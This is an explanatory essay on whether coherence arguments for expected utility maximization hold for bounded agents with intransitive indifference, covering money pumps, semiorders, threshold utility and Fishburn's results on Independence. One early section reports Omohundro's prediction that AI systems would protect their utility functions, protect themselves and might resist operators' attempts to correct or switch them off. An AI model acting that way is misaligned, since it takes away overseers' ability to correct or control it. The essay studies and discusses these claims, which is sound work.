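# Do coherence arguments for expected utility maximization survive intransitive indifference in bounded agents?

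## What do coherence arguments claim about capable AI agents?

Coherence arguments are a family of arguments that a sufficiently capable agent will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility. They share the idea that an agent that chooses in any other way can face a series of choices in which it loses something it values for nothing in return. They come from decision theory, the study of how agents choose or ought to choose. Since about 2007, writers on AI safety have used them to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

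### Expected utility and its axioms

Decision theorists treat a risky option as a lottery: a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails, is a lottery. So is $4 for certain, which has one outcome with probability 1. Expected utility theory gives each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, which stands for how much the agent wants it, and then averages these numbers by probability:

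EU(p) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

An expected utility maximizer picks the lottery with the highest average utility. Utility need not be proportional to money. If $0 has utility 0, $4 has utility 3 and $10 has utility 5, a ticket that pays $10 or $0 on a fair coin flip has an expected utility of 2.5. The agent therefore takes a certain $4 over the ticket, even though the ticket pays $5 on average.

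Why should an agent average utilities in this way, and not combine them by some other rule? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered in the 1940s with a theorem about preferences. Write A ≻ B when the agent strictly prefers A to B, A ~ B when it prefers neither, and A ≽ B when it likes A at least as much as B. The theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. An agent with job offers in Lima and Oslo ranks one above the other or values them exactly alike; it never simply lacks a ranking.
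- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then for any lottery C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
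- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B. Someone who prefers $2 to $1, and $1 to death, must accept some tiny enough risk of death for the extra dollar.

Transitivity applies to indifference as well as strict preference. If A ~ B and B ~ C, applying the axiom in both directions gives A ≽ C and C ≽ A, so A ~ C. Most discussions of coherence mention this consequence only briefly, but it matters a great deal for agents that cannot detect small differences.

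Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). This is a representation theorem, meaning that it shows a set of conditions on preferences to be equivalent to a numerical rule. The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything or to value any particular thing. The scale of the utilities is also arbitrary, since multiplying them all by 9.2 changes no choice. The theorem doesn't show why an agent should satisfy the axioms or what it would lose by violating them, so decision theorists use money pumps to argue for satisfying them.

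### The money pump

A money pump is a series of offers through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The best-known example in writing on AI goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a version with prices. A traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. The traveller starts in Berkeley and pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, $50 for another to San Jose, and $50 for a third back to Berkeley, losing $150 in total.

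One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Staying in Berkeley dominates the round trip, because the traveller ends up in Berkeley either way but saves $150 by staying. We can therefore see that something has gone wrong without deciding which city is best.

The example assumes that the agent cares about money and will pay to act on each of its preferences. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky addresses both assumptions in footnotes to a similar story about pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He writes that the penny can stand for wasted time, which the agent could have turned into other things it wants, and that a preference too weak to be worth a penny can be replaced with a stronger one, such as the wish that one's house not burn down. Replacing weak preferences is harmless when every preference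 in the circle can be made stronger, but not obviously so when the agent violates transitivity only because some differences are too small for it to act on.

Yudkowsky also gives a less simple example than circular preferences. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. No fixed exchange rate between the fruits can explain all her trades, and she would have been better off not trading.

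His example for Independence is the Allais paradox, a pattern of choice that psychologists find in many people. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9u($5m). The second requires 0.5u($1m) < 0.45u($5m), which simplifies to u($1m) < 0.9u($5m) and contradicts the first.

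To turn this into a loss, suppose that a coin flip decides whether the person gets nothing or goes on to the first pair of options, and that a switch sets which of those two options they would get. Before the flip they face the second pair, so they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the flip sends them on to the first pair, they pay another penny to move the switch back. If they get nothing, they have still lost the first penny. In both cases they would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

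### From money pumps to AI

The step from these stories to a prediction about AI is short. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), set it out in roughly these terms before attacking it:

1. There are theorems which establish that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected utility maximizer would.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
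3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as expected utility maximizers would.

Thornley traces the first premise to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who presented the von Neumann-Morgenstern result as derivable from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. A year later, in *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that AI systems would try to approximate rational economic behavior. He therefore expected almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. The argument matters for safety because a system with these drives might resist its operators when they try to correct it or switch it off.

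Yudkowsky broadened the argument's mathematical support, claiming that a large family of results, including Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, all point to expected utility, like "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He acknowledged that his own demonstrations were intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs of one. The argument later became familiar enough for the research group AI Impacts to publish a reference page on it, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). The page is useful mainly because it separates claims that earlier writers had conflated.

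One can draw three conclusions from a money pump, and they need different support. The most modest, and the usual one in philosophy, is that agents *ought* to be coherent. Johan Gustafsson, for example, defends the axioms as requirements of rationality in his 2022 book on money pumps. But an agent can fall short of what rationality requires. *AI prediction case study 5*, which critically examines Omohundro's paper, notes that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer.

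To conclude that agents *will* be coherent, one needs a process that makes them so. Arbital proposes optimization pressure. An agent or its programmers may notice that it has wasted $150 on taxis and correct the behavior, or its training may reward the cheaper behavior. None of this requires knowledge of decision theory. Because perfect coherence would take too much computation, Arbital predicts only that humans will be unable to predict any large violation in advance, since the agent can easily find and remove any violation that humans can easily find. Arbital also makes an exception for violations that do the agent no damage and so are not worth the computing power to remove.

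AI Impacts is more cautious still. It argues that the risk of loss will make an agent change itself only if the agent can detect its incoherence, has a realistic chance of losing enough to make the incoherence a priority, responds to that risk by becoming more coherent, and can alter its own preferences. If some of these conditions fail, the pressure toward coherence may exist but act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

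The third conclusion is that agents will be *goal-directed*, meaning that they will steadily push the world toward certain outcomes. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that coherence rules out no behavior, because even a robot that twitches on the floor maximizes a utility function that ranks that exact series of twitches highest. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that real systems would start from more ordinary preferences and move to more coherent versions of them. Her example, which AI Impacts repeats, is a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball. Under pressure to be coherent, it is more likely to settle on a rate of exactly twelve than to acquire some bizarre new goal. The existence of this pressure does not settle whether more coherent agents are more goal-directed.

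### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley objects to the first premise. He reviewed the results that people cite as coherence theorems and found none that establishes it. Dominated strategies do not appear in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, in Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given, or in the similar Bolker-Jeffrey theorem. Cox's theorem constrains only an agent's degrees of belief, as do the Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that guarantee a loss. Wald's complete class theorem does concern domination, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot be a reason to have such preferences.

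Money-pump arguments remain, but they rest on substantive assumptions, one of which Thornley thinks is doubtful. His case focuses on Completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. This is a preferential gap rather than exact indifference, because any small improvement would break an exact tie. Such an agent might trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, ending with something strictly worse than it could have had. But its preferences permit these trades without requiring either.

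Thornley argues that an agent can block every money pump for Completeness, without ever acting against a preference, by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. The proof assumes that strict preference is transitive and that the agent knows which offers are coming and can foresee its own later choices. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between B and C. Because it looks ahead, it would do this only if at least one of B and C was not worse than A. The policy would make the agent act against a preference if the agent preferred B to C but could not choose B because A ≻ B. But then A ≻ C by transitivity, so both options would be worse than A and the agent would not have passed A up.

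Many of the comments were about the title. One reader wrote that coherence theorems clearly exist if the term covers any result about agents that satisfy certain principles, and compared denying this to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions can fail. That may be right about the word, but it doesn't support the first premise. The same reader doubted that anyone believes advanced AI must be perfectly coherent, since a powerful system could violate an axiom in some case that never matters. Thornley answered that he was denying the much weaker claim that every agent that is not an expected utility maximizer follows a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

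Charlie Steiner replied that an agent that sticks to its past choices has incomplete preferences plus a memory on the inside, but after enough choices it may look from the outside as if its preferences were complete. Others added that decision theory is about behavior, not what goes on inside the agent. Thornley responded that a prediction needs some account of what the preferences are about. An agent that pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavors, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. Once that is settled, an observer can see the policy at work without looking inside the agent. This answers the objection about behavior better than it answers Steiner's, which was about agents with long histories, and Thornley said that he was still working out his view. Another commenter raised the amount of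 memory the policy requires, which is a real burden for a bounded agent because it would have to keep track of everything it had ever refused.

The following year John Wentworth and David Lorell offered an actual theorem, for a deliberately small setting. In Wentworth and Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), an agent moves through a series of states until a final time. Chance plays no part, and only the final state has any value. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action in each state at each time. The best value still within reach from state S at time t is

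V(S, t) = max V(S′, t+1), taken over the states S′ that the agent can reach in one step,

and a policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest V within reach. Suppose that a policy could move to either A or B from two different states, and goes to A from one and to B from the other. If it is optimal, the first move requires V(A) ≥ V(B) and the second requires V(B) ≥ V(A), so the two must be equal. The final states to which A and B lead must then be equal in value too. These equalities link up: if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. When the chain takes in every final state, the policy is optimal only for an agent to which all endings are equally good. One such policy is to stay put forever in a world where every state is within reach of every other.

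Wentworth and Lorell stress that the proof in *A simple toy coherence theorem* involves no trades and no adversary, so the objection that nobody will bother to money-pump an AI does not apply. The theorem also answers Shah, because it concerns only utility over final states, not utility over arbitrary patterns of behavior. But Wentworth and Lorell call it a toy, and the proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in. A commenter asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to come from the restricted class of agents that maximize utility over final states. The theorem also measures a policy against numerical values, which are complete and transitive by construction, so it gives Thornley's agent, whose preferences are incomplete, little reason to change.

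Limited discrimination matters when the argument links equalities. Suppose a policy sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A, is just as changeable between B and C, but always picks C over A. The exact theorem implies that all three have equal value, so the steady choice of C over A reflects no preference. Wentworth and Lorell also sketch an approximate version, in which changeable choices between two states show only that their values differ by at most a small amount ε. The values of A and C can then differ by as much as 2ε, so the agent may really prefer C.

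### A circle with one strict preference

Grace's creature with the colored balls fits this pattern. Let A be ten blue balls, B one red ball and C fifteen blue balls. The creature is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but if it likes blue balls at all, it prefers C to A. So A ≽ B and B ≽ C, but A ≽ C is false. This violates transitivity, so no utility function can represent these preferences in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

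Suppose we try to pump the creature for money the way the taxis pumped the traveller. If it holds ten blue balls, it will gladly pay a penny to have fifteen. It won't pay to swap the fifteen blue balls for the red one, or the red one for ten blue ones, because in neither case does it prefer what it would get. If both swaps were free, it might accept them and end up back at ten blue balls, a penny poorer. But it could also refuse either swap without going against any of its preferences. The traveller went around the whole circle because they had a strict preference for every leg of the trip, while the creature has a strict preference only for the first trade.

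An agent with intransitive indifference therefore violates an axiom of expected utility theory without having the cycle of strict preferences that the simple money pump requires. If a capable agent can keep these preferences without losing anything by it, the first premise of the coherence argument is false for an ordinary kind of bounded agent. The premise may still hold if some other series of offers can force the agent into a loss.

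## What is intransitive indifference, and why would a bounded agent have it?

Grace's creature with the colored balls shows intransitive indifference. This pattern usually arises because an agent can't detect small differences, or doesn't bother to act on them, but does act on the larger difference they add up to. Psychologists and economists have studied such preferences since the middle of the twentieth century. They found that the preferences violate transitivity in a limited and orderly way, and that a utility function with a threshold can still describe them.

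### Luce's cups of coffee

Economists usually assume that preferences form a weak order, which means that both strict preference and indifference are transitive. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce thought this unrealistic. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) takes up the objection that such a theory requires people to discriminate perfectly between utilities, which they do not do.

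Luce's best-known example, repeated in Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), begins with a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagines 401 cups that run from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. He takes it as evident that the person will be indifferent between neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, the person would also be indifferent between one cube and five, but the person prefers one. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021), in *Unit representation of semiorders I*, trace an earlier, similar example about bread and cheese to the economist Armstrong in 1939.

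Suppose that an agent can have coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar, and that these have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. Its threshold is 1, so it prefers one cup to another only if the utility is higher by more than 1. The agent is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, because the utilities in each pair differ by only 0.6. But it prefers three lumps to one, because the difference is 1.2.

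Two lumps are still better than one on the agent's own utility scale, but the difference is too small to affect its choice. A weak order doesn't allow for such differences, which is why Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, say the usual assumption implies virtually perfect discriminating power.

### Interval orders and semiorders

Giving up transitive indifference doesn't mean that any pattern of preferences is possible. A preference relation is an interval order if the agent never prefers an option to itself and the relation meets the following condition:

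- Two pairs: if a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.

It is a semiorder if it meets a further condition as well:

- Chain of three plus one: if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then for every option d, a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

Each condition rules out one pattern in a diagram where every option is a dot and an arrow runs from the better option to the worse one wherever the agent has a strict preference. The two-pairs condition rules out two separate arrows with no arrow connecting one pair to the other. An agent would have this pattern if it preferred sweet coffee to bitter coffee and sweet tea to bitter tea, but had no preference between either coffee and either tea.

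A threshold alone can't explain an agent that prefers sweet coffee to bitter coffee and sweet tea to bitter tea but has no preference between any coffee and any tea. Sweet tea's utility exceeds bitter tea's by more than the threshold. If sweet coffee has at least as much utility as sweet tea, then its utility does too, so the agent also prefers sweet coffee to bitter tea. If sweet tea has more utility than sweet coffee, the agent also prefers sweet tea to bitter coffee, for the same reason. An agent with only the first two preferences probably has trouble comparing coffee with tea at all, which is incomparability rather than poor discrimination.

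The other drawing has three dots in a chain, with arrows from a to b, from b to c and, since strict preference is transitive, from a to c. A fourth dot, d, has no arrow to or from any of them. If coffees with five, three and one lumps have utilities of 2.4, 1.2 and 0, the agent prefers five lumps to three, and three to one. There is no other drink for which the agent would lack a preference between it and each of these coffees, because that drink would need a utility of at least 1.4 to be within 1 of the five-lump cup and at most 1 to be within 1 of the one-lump cup. This argument depends on the threshold being the same for every comparison. If the agent could judge some unfamiliar drink only very roughly, it might have no preference between that drink and any of the three coffees. Its preferences could then be an interval order without being a semiorder.

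Strict preference is transitive in both semiorders and interval orders. If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, the two-pairs condition gives either a ≻ c or b ≻ b. The agent never prefers an option to itself, so a ≻ c. Strict preferences therefore can't form a circle, because applying transitivity around the circle would imply that the agent prefers some option to itself. This means that the preferences of the traveller who paid for three taxis form neither a semiorder nor an interval order. A fixed threshold can explain why an agent is indifferent between options that differ slightly, but it can't explain circular strict preferences like the traveller's.

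### Utility with a threshold

The conditions above make no mention of numbers. In 1958 the logician Dana Scott and the philosopher Patrick Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, they are equivalent to a numerical rule. In Suzuki's statement of the theorem, δ is any positive number, and a relation ≻ on a finite set is a semiorder if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all options x and y,

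x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Preferences with a constant threshold satisfy the conditions, which is easy to check. The converse is also true but harder to prove. If an agent's preferences over finitely many options satisfy the conditions, then some utilities with a constant threshold represent them, even if nothing inside the agent resembles a utility or a threshold. This is the same kind of result as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it concerns options in general and doesn't tell us how the agent should value a lottery.

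Interval orders have a similar representation with a threshold that may vary. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, give each option a range of utility values instead of a single value. The agent prefers x to y exactly when the whole range for x lies above the whole range for y. They credit the result to Peter Fishburn and Boris Mirkin, who found it independently in the early 1970s. Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, writes the rule in a form closer to the Scott-Suppes theorem:

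x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ(y).

The two forms are equivalent if u(y) is the bottom of the range for y and δ(y) is its width. The threshold depends only on the worse option in the comparison. If every range has the same width, the threshold is constant and the relation is a semiorder. In the coffee example, one lump has the range 0 to 1, two lumps 0.6 to 1.6, and three lumps 1.2 to 2.2. The range for two lumps overlaps both of the others, but the ranges for one and three lumps don't touch.

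The Scott-Suppes theorem can fail when there are infinitely many options. Bouyssou and Pirlot trace this failure to endless chains of strict preference that have an upper or lower limit. For example, there could be an endless series of prizes, each strictly better than the one before, and a grand prize strictly better than all of them. Each step must raise utility by more than δ, so the utilities in the series grow without bound, and no finite number is high enough for the grand prize. Interval orders don't have this problem when the options can be listed one by one, because their thresholds can shrink along the series. A bounded agent may face only finitely many options, but there are infinitely many lotteries over even two outcomes, so a theory of risky choice with thresholds needs further assumptions.

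Although the agent is indifferent between many pairs of options, its preferences can still be used to rank them. Bouyssou and Pirlot use a relation called the trace, in which x ranks at least as high as y if x beats everything that y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y. For a semiorder, the trace is complete and transitive. In the coffee example, the agent prefers three lumps to one but not to two, so two lumps rank above one. It prefers three lumps to one but doesn't prefer two to one, so three lumps rank above two. An agent that can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups could in principle work out which is sweeter by comparing each of them with a third, though it might not make the effort.

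### What a threshold reveals about utility

A threshold also makes utility more informative. If an agent's preferences over options without risk form a weak order, they fix only the ranking. Utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 describe such an agent no better than 0, 1 and 500, since both put the three cups in the same order. The agent's choices among the cups therefore don't show whether the third lump adds more utility than the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recovered the sizes of such differences from choices between lotteries.

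A semiorder lets us measure differences in utility without using gambles. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, describe the resulting utility as "almost unique". Suppose that u and v both represent the same semiorder with the same threshold δ. If there are enough options, v must rise by δ whenever u rises by δ, and so by 10δ whenever u rises by 10δ. We can therefore measure differences by counting thresholds. If x is more than four but at most five thresholds above y, and y is more than one but at most two above z, then every utility function that represents these preferences with that threshold will agree that x is better than y by more than y is better than z.

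The word "almost" allows for some freedom within each step of the ruler. Suppose the amount of sugar can vary continuously and each lump adds 0.6 to utility. A difference of one threshold is then about 1.67 lumps anywhere on the scale. The agent's choices don't fix how utility rises within the first 1.67 lumps, so we could give two lumps a utility of 0.3 instead of 0.6. But we would then have to repeat the same adjustment in every higher step. In Argenziano and Gilboa's notation, any replacement has the form v = f(u), where f is increasing and f(a + δ) = f(a) + δ for every a.

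The need for enough options is a real restriction. With only the three cups, utilities of 0, 0.1 and 1.05 produce the same preferences as 0, 0.6 and 1.2, even though in the first set the third lump adds more than nine times as much utility as the second. An observer with a short list of options therefore learns little about how large the differences in utility are. With a long enough list, the utility is nearly fixed however small the threshold is, as long as it isn't zero. So a weak order is a poor approximation of a semiorder in at least this respect, even when the agent discriminates finely.

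### Where thresholds come from

The most familiar source of intransitive indifference is limited perception. In the nineteenth century the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner studied the just-noticeable difference, the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person recognizes as an increase. Luce meant semiorders to be a non-statistical counterpart to this idea. A program can have a threshold for a similar reason. *Perceptual matching and sorites* (Dzhafarov and Perry, 2014) describes a program that prints "they match" when two numbers differ by less than 0.01. For this program, 1 matches 1.008 and 1.008 matches 1.012, but 1 does not match 1.012. Programmers often build in tolerances like this so that tiny errors in arithmetic won't change a result.

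An agent can have imprecise utilities and still have transitive indifference. Suppose the coffee agent rounds each utility to the nearest whole number before comparing. One lump becomes 0, while two and three lumps both become 1. The agent now prefers either two or three lumps to one and is indifferent between two and three, which is a weak order. Indifference is transitive here because rounding sorts the options into groups, and the agent is indifferent between two options exactly when they are in the same group. Dzhafarov and Perry draw much the same distinction between judging cups one at a time, as "too sweet" or "not too sweet", and judging pairs of cups as the same or different. An AI system that stores its estimates at low precision therefore need not have a threshold that makes indifference intransitive. It will have one if the imprecision enters when it compares two estimates.

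An agent may also stop deliberating when two options look close. A delivery robot might quickly estimate that the travel times of two routes differ by less than five seconds. If a better estimate would take ten seconds to compute, the robot loses more time by computing it than it could lose by taking the slower route, so it does better to treat the routes as equal and pick either. If it follows the same policy for every pair of routes, and its quick estimates are accurate enough, its preferences will have a threshold of five seconds.

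An agent can have this kind of indifference even when it is able to see the difference between its options. Dzhafarov and Perry mention a person who doesn't care whether she gets one more cent, although she understands the difference and would start to care if a cent bought more. The robot's threshold would likewise shrink if computing became cheaper or its deliveries more urgent. Arbital's exception for incoherence that isn't worth the computing power to remove seems to apply here, at least when the robot makes the choice only once.

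Satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, is another possible source. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who argued that limits on information and computation make optimization impossible. Suzuki calls maximizing utility with a threshold a typical example of satisficing. This describes some satisficers but not all. An agent that accepts any coffee with a utility of at least 1 sorts the cups into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so its indifference is transitive, for the same reason as when it rounds. To get a semiorder, "good enough" has to be relative to the alternative. An agent that keeps the cup it has unless another is better by more than 1 will exchange one lump for three, but won't exchange one for two or two for three.

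Finally, an agent may hold its estimates as ranges and prefer one option to another only when every value in the first range is better than every value in the second. Suppose a navigation system estimates that the motorway will take 40 to 50 minutes, the ferry 55 to 60, the bridge 65 to 75 and a back road 45 to 70. It prefers the motorway to the ferry and the ferry to the bridge, but it has no preference between the back road and any other route, because the back road's range overlaps all three of the others. This is a chain of three plus one, which no constant threshold can produce. The system's preferences form an interval order but not a semiorder, because it knows much less about the back road than about the ferry.

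The range rule can leave the system indifferent to a change that only makes an option worse. If a one-minute detour is added to the back road, the drive takes 46 to 71 minutes instead of 45 to 70. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the system has no preference between them, although most agents would prefer to avoid the detour. Koida argues that people readily prefer an option that is slightly better in every respect but often remain indifferent when each option is better in some way. He therefore lets the threshold depend on both options being compared, and he distinguishes indifference due to imperfect discrimination from indifference due to uncertainty about one's own tastes, which is closer to incomparability.

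### Thresholds from random error

So far the agent's responses have been predictable. Real comparisons are often noisy, and an agent may choose differently between the same two cups on different days. One can still derive a semiorder if the noise is equally large for every option.

Suppose that the agent estimates the utility of each option with a random error and chooses the option with the higher estimate. The errors are independent of one another and follow the same bell curve for every option. The agent chooses x over y when the error for y minus the error for x is less than u(x) − u(y). Let F(t) be the probability that this difference between the errors is less than t. Then

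P(x over y) = F(u(x) − u(y)).

F increases with t, and F(0) = ½, since two equally good options are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose the agent prefers x to y if it chooses x more often than p, where p is a cutoff between ½ and 1. Because F is increasing, this happens exactly when u(x) − u(y) is greater than δ, where F(δ) = p. Since p is more than ½, δ is positive. The preferences therefore have a constant threshold, so they form a semiorder.

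Psychologists typically use a cutoff of 75%, according to Argenziano and Gilboa. The coffee agent has a threshold of 1 at this cutoff if its errors have a standard deviation of about 1.05. It then chooses two lumps over one about 66% of the time, three over two equally often, and three over one about 79% of the time. Only the last figure is above 75%, so the agent is indifferent between neighbouring amounts but prefers three lumps to one.

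With these percentages, the agent would strictly prefer more sugar in every comparison if the cutoff were 60%, and would be indifferent among all three cups if it were 80%. Each cutoff gives a semiorder, with fewer strict preferences as the cutoff rises. Roberts (1969), in *Homogeneous Families of Semiorders and the Theory of Probabilistic Consistency*, found that several formal definitions of probabilistic consistency for preferences are roughly equivalent to having a consistent family of semiorders like this one. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) uses two thresholds in the same model because the smallest difference that people sometimes perceive can be smaller than the smallest they perceive reliably.

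Dzhafarov and Perry think the role of the cutoff undermines the usual account of human perception. They argue that judgments of very similar stimuli are always partly random, so it makes no sense to call it evident that neighbouring cups will seem the same. A standard definition in psychology avoids a cutoff above ½ by saying that two stimuli match if an observer judges each to be the greater half of the time. Under that definition, only cups with equal utility would match for the coffee agent, so matching would be transitive.

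They also tested people with another standard method, in which an observer adjusts one stimulus until it appears to match another. Three participants moved a dot inside a circle until its position seemed to match that of a dot in a second circle, then matched the dot in a third circle to one of these, and so on around the three circles hundreds of times. If matching were intransitive, the dots should have drifted systematically from one round to the next. Only two of Dzhafarov and Perry's 108 statistical tests for such drift were significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance.

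This is good evidence against treating Luce's example as an established fact about perception, and Luce himself later moved to a definition based on cutoffs. But the experiment is about whether things look the same, and Dzhafarov and Perry explicitly set preferences aside. It doesn't count against an agent whose tolerance is part of its program, or one that ignores small differences because they aren't worth its time. If an agent is merely noisy, though, the same choices can look like a weak order or like intransitive indifference, depending on how often it must choose an option before we say it prefers it. Such an agent still leans towards two lumps over one, since it chooses two about twice as often. It also chooses one lump over three about a fifth of the time, a mistake that an agent with a fixed threshold would never make.

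The amount of noise can also depend on which options are being compared. Two coffees that differ only in their sugar are probably easier to compare than a coffee and a tea, even if the difference in utility is the same. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) study agents whose choices depend on the difference in utility relative to how dissimilar the options are. For such an agent, a difference of 0.6 between two coffees might count as a strict preference while a difference of 1.2 between a coffee and a tea does not, so no single threshold on that utility scale would describe both.

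## Does the expected utility theorem hold when preferences have a threshold?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that indifference is transitive, so it doesn't apply to an agent with a threshold. Replacing the weak order with a semiorder and keeping the other axioms doesn't extend the theorem to such agents, because a semiorder over lotteries that satisfies Independence is always a weak order. There is an expected utility theorem for threshold agents, but it needs a weaker form of Independence.

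### Independence leaves no room for a threshold

Peter Fishburn discovered the problem in 1968. His *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) leaves the three-step proof as an exercise. Suppose an agent's preferences form a semiorder and satisfy Independence. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between p and q and between q and r, but prefers p to r. Let m be a coin flip between p and r.

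1. Mix each side of p ≻ r half and half with p. The better side remains p and the worse side becomes m, so Independence gives p ≻ m.
2. Mix each side with r instead. The better side becomes m and the worse side remains r, so m ≻ r.
3. Since p ≻ m and m ≻ r, the chain of three plus one condition requires either p ≻ q or q ≻ r. But the agent is indifferent between q and both of the others, which is a contradiction.

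The first two steps of the proof fail for the coffee agent, which has a threshold, though the third is sound. The agent's utilities for one, two and three lumps are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and its threshold is 1, so it prefers three lumps to one. Independence then requires it to prefer three lumps to a coin flip between three lumps and one, and to prefer the coin flip to one lump. But the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.6, so both differences are 0.6, which is below the threshold, and the agent is indifferent in both cases.

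Mixing shrinks differences in expected utility in exact proportion to the probability involved:

EU(αp + (1−α)r) − EU(αq + (1−α)r) = α(EU(p) − EU(q))

With α at 1%, a utility difference of 1.2 shrinks to 0.012, but independence still requires a strict preference, as it would if α were one in a billion. For an agent that averages utilities, the axiom therefore requires the ability to detect arbitrarily small differences in utility, as well as consistency. Suppose that destruction would lower a robot's utility by 1,000 units and that its threshold is 1. The robot prefers survival to destruction, but it has no preference between two routes that are identical except for a 0.05% risk of destruction on one, because that risk lowers expected utility by only 0.5.

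Interval orders are more general than semiorders, but Fishburn's book shows that they run into nearly the same trouble. Here the agent must satisfy Independence for indifference as well as for strict preference, so that p ~ q also survives mixing. Suppose again that p ≻ r while q is indifferent to both, and consider four lotteries:

- a = ¾p + ¼r
- b = ½p + ½r
- c = ½p + ½q
- d = ¼p + ½q + ¼r

Lotteries a and b differ only in a quarter of the probability, which goes to p in a and to r in b, so a ≻ b. The same is true of c and d, so c ≻ d. Lotteries a and d differ only in half of the probability, which goes to p in a and to q in d, so a ~ d. Similarly, c and b differ only in half of the probability, which goes to q in c and to r in b, so c ~ b. But the two-pairs condition requires that if a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b. This is a contradiction, so indifference has to be transitive here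 too.

If only strict preference has to survive mixing, some interval orders meet this requirement and still have intransitive indifference. For example, an agent might rank lotteries over a single prize by the chance of winning, except that it can't compare a zero chance with any other. Its strict preferences survive mixing, because mixing a positive chance of winning with any other lottery leaves a positive chance. Its indifference is intransitive, because it is indifferent between 0% and 20%, and between 0% and 80%, but prefers 80% to 20%. This doesn't help a threshold agent, though, because the agent in the example can tell apart any two positive chances, however close.

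Fishburn's result could help defenders of coherence arguments. If they have a good argument that agents ought to satisfy Independence, then any agent whose preferences form a semiorder ought to have transitive indifference too, and they don't need a separate money pump to show it. But a bounded agent can't respond to arbitrarily small differences, so by the same result it can't satisfy Independence, and defenders of the axiom have to explain why an agent should do something it can't. The dispute about indifference therefore becomes largely a dispute about Independence, and about whether anyone can exploit an agent that violates it.

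Another way out is to keep Independence and assume less about the structure of preferences. Fishburn gives a theorem of this kind, which he credits largely to Robert Aumann. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, strict preference is transitive, and a suitable continuity condition holds. Suppose also that p ≻ q if and only if every mixture of p with a third lottery is better than the same mixture of q. Then there is a utility function such that

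if p ≻ q, then EU(p) > EU(q).

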